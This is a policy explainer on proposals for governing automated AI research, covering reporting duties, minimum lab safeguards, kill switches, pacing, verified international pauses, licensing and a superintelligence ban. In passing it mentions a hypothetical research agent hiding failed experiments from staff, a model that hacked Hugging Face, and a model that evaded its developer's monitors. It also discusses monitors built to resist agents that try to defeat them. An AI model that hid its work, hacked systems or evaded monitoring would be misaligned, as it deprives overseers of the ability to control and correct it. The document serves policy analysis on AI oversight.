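In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded in August with a 23-point plan. IFP found some evidence for the letter's claim that companies are close to automating their research. It thought the claims that this automation is dangerous and that pacing is the right response rested more on argument than on measurement. Its plan therefore prioritizes steps that would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small, starting with better information and more government expertise.

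IFP wants companies to publish how much computing goes to AI-designed experiments and how much to human-designed ones, how often people review or correct each kind of task, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. The lab might report, for example, that experiments designed by its research agent used 70% of its experimental computing, and that researchers intervened in one experiment in twenty.

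Reporting these figures would remain voluntary under the plan. IFP wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require disclosure only of risk management, incidents and the documents that set out how a model should behave. It worries that details of some breakthroughs could help foreign rivals, but accepts that companies could give sensitive material to the government alone. A duty to report the figures confidentially to the government would address that worry and cover labs that now publish nothing.

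The plan discusses two reporting bills. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, developers would periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, much as SB 53 requires in California. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, is closer to a rule about AI development. A lab would have to report any model, even one used only in-house, that had shown "when unprompted" that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research. The research agent might well have that ability, but it works on questions that researchers give it, so the lab could argue that everything the agent does is prompted.

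A third bill, the bipartisan Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, to track how well AI systems do AI research on their own. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a release from Rep. George Whitesides' office, evaluators could also request a developer's internal figures, including estimates of the work completed without human review. These figures would help fill the largest gap in what the labs now disclose about their coding agents. But the release presents this power as part of the testing agreements between companies and the government, so a lab without an agreement might never receive a request.

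Reporting also requires staff who can understand the answers. IFP recommends a budget for CAISI of at least $84 million a year, based on an earlier proposal for 184 staff. That is about five times as many staff as the EU unit that evaluates models had in August, but $84 million is still less than 1% of a lab's research budget if the lab spends $10 billion a year. CAISI could then place staff inside the labs to see what the research agent is working on without waiting for a quarterly summary.

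Officials who work inside a company every day may come to see its risks as the company does, or hope for a job there. IFP would also let CAISI sign contracts with the labs, for instance to subsidise computing for their safety teams, which would give it a business relationship with the companies it watches. The plan gives CAISI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, which would help its findings reach someone with power but would not remove the conflict of interest. Moving officials between labs and making them wait before taking jobs there would do more to reduce that conflict.

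### Minimum safeguards inside the lab

Reporting duties let the research agent carry on as before. A stricter law would also require precautions. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed as a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They left open what counts as meaningful approval, so a researcher who approves a method she does not understand has arguably complied.

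Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, tried to fill that gap after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They make four recommendations:

1. Staff should thoroughly understand how the lab trains and tests its models and makes them safe, even when agents do the work. They should not let AI systems judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.
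2. The lab should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computers, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. The tools should work even if the agents try to defeat them.
3. The lab should quickly tell its government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it has not released.
4. The lab should protect its critical software against theft by outsiders, by its own staff and by the AI systems themselves.

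Under the first recommendation, the lab could use a research agent's method in a full-scale model only if a researcher could explain it. The training grader's scores would not be enough to show that a model was safe. Under the second, the lab could match every job the agent starts to an approved question and budget, and investigate any job that matches neither.

The first two safeguards should be in place by the time agents automate most of the lab's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point at which giving up its agents would reduce the lab's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If agents multiply the work each person gets done by some factor, giving them up divides the lab's total labour by that factor. The layoffs divide it by two, so the lab crosses the threshold when the factor exceeds two. Anthropic's research staff estimated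 the factor at about four in March 2026, so the company had crossed the threshold unless they overestimated by a factor of two or more.

The other two safeguards have a later deadline, which may never arrive. They should be ready before agents could reach catastrophic abilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" here means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

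The first recommendation would probably slow a lab down the most. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and a lab that waited for people to understand every important method would be limited by how fast they could do that. The fourth recommendation would probably cost the most. IFP cites estimates by the research organisation RAND of $37–50 million for a small trial data centre that could run models securely, and $277–345 million for a larger version.

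Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds, which are not binding, as "communication tools, not triggers for action". A law based on them would need a way to test whether terms like "thoroughly understand" apply. An inspector could pick a method at random from the lab's latest model and ask the person responsible why it is safe and what evidence would change their mind. Timing is a harder problem. Clymer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a lab that began when the paper appeared would not be ready before 2027, and Anthropic had probably crossed the first threshold by then.

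Another safeguard is a reliable way to turn a model off. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The shutdown power would be useful only if officials learned of the danger in time. Under this safeguard, the lab could keep using the research agent but would have to be able to stop every copy of it and, ideally, every experiment it had started.

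### Pacing the riskiest research

IFP considers the term "pacing" vague and proposes a narrower meaning than a speed limit for all AI. Experts would first identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A lab that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff out of that activity. Those resources could go to wider use of existing AI or to research that makes further automation safer.

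Suppose the research agent uses 40,000 chips to look for better training methods, and tests show that it has begun to hide failed experiments from staff. If a pacing rule cut it to 10,000 chips, the other 30,000 could serve customers or help researchers find out why the agent hides its failures. This is IFP's answer to the objection that slowing AI research also slows safety research. It works as long as the lab can separate safety research from other AI research, which is difficult for methods that make a model both safer and more capable.

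Under the plan, CAISI would draft guidelines with the companies and outside experts. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, the amount of human oversight, the division of resources, and ways to keep the companies commercially viable during a shift. IFP does not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines yet, and it does not argue that today's automation justifies using them. It thinks their main value would be in getting government and industry to plan ahead for explosive growth in AI's abilities.

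IFP has doubts about its own proposal. It does not know which activities to pace, where the freed resources would do the most good, or how much time officials would have to decide if progress stayed exponential. A slowdown could also delay new medicines and economic growth. But IFP fears that without a plan, a frightened public would demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres. It also says that even deliberately paced research might improve AI much faster than today's research does. The biggest gap in the proposal is that IFP does not specify what would persuade a lab to give up the work most likely to put it ahead.

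California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act would instead compel labs to cap the share of computing they use for recursive self-improvement, and would make the fastest-moving labs wait before using a new model internally to train others. Focal News reports that labs would also publish monthly figures on how they divide computing between safety and capabilities, which independent evaluators would verify. A state office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes these as "speed limits", while KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package of bills that would establish a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The difference depends largely on where the limits are set, since a cap of zero would be a moratorium.

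The waiting period could affect the research agent more than the cap would. If the lab finishes a new model every three months and has to wait two months before using it to build the next, the agent will spend two months of every three working with the previous model. Staff would have those two months to find flaws in the new model before it could pass them on to the next. However, if the bill covers only improvement without human input, as the state's November recommendations do, the agent would probably be exempt from both limits.

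### Checking that rivals have stopped

A state or national law can slow only the labs within its reach, so their foreign rivals can carry on. Anthropic therefore argued in June 2026 for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development in a way that each participant could verify. It expects that it would slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, which would have to specify what starts and ends the pause and who settles disputes.

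Verification is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and its chips and electricity have many ordinary uses. A lab that secretly kept its research agent working during a pause could take the lead. Anthropic points out that the world has built ways to verify arms treaties, but that these took decades. IFP describes four methods that might work for AI:

- Meters in a data centre record signals such as power use, from which inspectors infer what kind of work is running.
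- Secure hardware in the chips proves certain facts about how the lab uses them without revealing the work itself.
- An automatic system reruns a small sample of a lab's jobs and checks that the results match what the lab declared.
- A trusted AI system examines confidential records, reports only whether the lab kept the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

Rerunning a sample of jobs would be better at catching disguised work in the research agent's many small experiments than in a single large run. Suppose inspectors rerun a random 1% of jobs and always recognise a false description. If the lab disguises 500 experiments, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If it disguises one huge training run as one job, the chance is only 1%. Inspectors would therefore need to sample by amount of computing rather than number of jobs. An AI inspector could also miss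 a breach because of its own flaws, just as a faulty grader misses a bad answer, and it would itself belong in the new category because it supervises the work of building AI.

None of the four methods is mature. By what IFP calls optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on them. Testing is expensive because a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and donors to pay for the work. It also suggests a contest in which teams sign a mock agreement, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. Even good tools would miss undeclared data centres, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for them. Until the tools exist, IFP expects a reliable international agreement to require large-scale inspections or the closure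 of data centres.

IFP proposes that the United States extend its lead over China before slowing down, to address the fear of losing it. It estimates the current lead at about eight months. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection of model weights, and action against Chinese companies that train on American models' outputs could in the best case extend it to more than two years. A six-month slowdown would then use up a smaller share of the lead. The two-year figure comes from an organisation that favours those controls, and IFP concedes that the theft of one model could quickly erase the lead. A larger national lead also wouldn't help a cautious American lab whose closest rival is another American lab, though a law that binds both would.

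Anthropic's position is convenient for the company, which can support a pause without having to begin one until somebody builds a way to verify it. Anthropic accepts that a single lab could pause immediately, but argues that this would only change which lab was ahead. That argument is plausible for a pause of many months but weaker for a short one, since OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn of 2026 without waiting for anyone else.

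### Licensing self-improving models

Under a licensing law, the lab would need permission before the research agent did certain work. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a bill of this kind (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*). It would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that, without human involvement, change their basic goals or the controls for containing them and shutting them down. The ban would end once federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. As of 29 September 2026, Khanna had shared a summary with CNBC but had not introduced the bill, and he is not known to have introduced it since.

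Whether the ban would cover the research agent depends on what "recursively self-improve" means. The agent is exempt if the term requires full automation. If a loop with limited human direction also counts, the agent may be covered, since it helps design the model it will later run on. Requiring full automation would give the lab a strong reason to keep one human signature in the process, even if the person signing did not understand what the agent had done. The ban would be harder to avoid if the exemption also required human understanding of the agent's work, as Clymer and colleagues recommend.

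The agency would also license the training and deployment of models. The research agent may start hundreds of small training runs a week, and requiring a separate licence for each would halt its work. The agency could instead license the whole research programme or exempt runs below a certain size.

Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency, so they might notice within days if the agent exceeded its licence. Staff who disabled safeguards, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties. This could deter a manager from switching off a monitor to save computing power. Unless the final text exempted authorised tests, it could also deter a safety researcher from switching one off to learn whether a second monitor would catch a misbehaving agent.

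Licences can protect the companies that already have them from new competitors. The bill would require extensive liability insurance, which a large lab could afford more easily than a start-up. One of IFP's conditions for good policy is that it should not concentrate power in a few companies. Stan reports that Khanna based the bill on talks with safety nonprofits and not on what AI executives asked for. That gives the draft some protection against industry influence, but companies could still lobby the agency for years afterwards. The agency's focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI would help newcomers more than the bill's origins do, provided the final text exempted smaller developers from the insurance and licensing rules.

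### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the strictest proposal on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

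Press reports made the ban sound narrower than its sponsors' summary did. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that only matched people at most office work could therefore be illegal, although few researchers would call it superintelligent. The summary also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

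The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders treats self-improvement as a warning sign of superintelligence. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. A coding agent that can edit the software it runs in arguably has the last of these. The deception criterion could make it illegal to build "model organisms" for studying deception. It might also cover GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when the company instructed it to try.

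If its work counted as advanced AI development, the research agent would have to stop during the pause. Afterwards, the lab would need to include the agent in the development plans it submitted. The earlier check on those plans would matter more than approval before public release, which would not affect an agent that never leaves the lab.

Some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument against self-regulation, but it does not address the concern about China. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the pause would begin before any agreement existed.

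Employees of leading AI companies are among the bill's supporters. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The ban would be worth losing a technological lead if he is right, but it could sacrifice large benefits for little gain in safety if the danger is as uncertain as IFP believes. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has opposed tighter oversight.

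### A committee to choose among the bills

In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress proposes that Congress address the danger of automated AI research through a joint select committee, a temporary body with members from both the House and the Senate. The think tank considers the threat serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

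Such a committee would impose no duties on the research agent. It could take evidence from the labs and settle on one definition of self-improvement, which the Khanna and Sanders-Casar proposals describe differently. Whether it would be faster than the usual process depends on its powers and members. In 2011 Congress promised a quick vote on any plan approved by a joint select committee on the federal deficit, but the members failed to agree on one.

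### Who would have to do what

Severe penalties have little effect if nobody learns of a breach, so a licence or a ban still needs the reporting, inspectors and monitoring tools that the milder proposals would create. Several proposals do not explain how an authority would discover a breach, and for these the last column gives the most likely way.

| Duty | Who would have to do what | Effect on the research agent | How a breach would be noticed |
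|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The lab supplies figures on automated research; CAISI analyses them | It keeps working, but the lab must measure what it does | Officials in the lab, whistleblowers, or figures that do not match computing records |
| Minimum safeguards | The lab keeps staff who understand its methods, monitors computing, prevents theft and warns the government | Its methods wait until a person understands them | Staff cannot explain a method, or a job matches no approved project |
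| Shutdown power | The lab maintains an off switch; Homeland Security can order its use | It works until an order arrives | A failed drill, or activity after an order |
| Pacing | An authority sets thresholds or caps; the lab moves computing to other work | It gets fewer chips, or waits longer for new models | Independent checks of the lab's computing reports |
| Verified pause | Labs in several countries stop and let others check | It stops frontier work until the agreed end of the pause | Meters, reruns of sample jobs, and intelligence on undeclared data centres |
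| Licensing | The lab applies to a federal agency, buys insurance and admits auditors | It needs approval if its work counts as recursive self-improvement | Auditors working inside the lab |
| Ban on superintelligence | The lab halts advanced development; a federal department writes rules and monitors frontier systems | It stops during the pause, and permanently if it has a banned ability | Federal monitoring, or a whistleblower if the lab hides the system |
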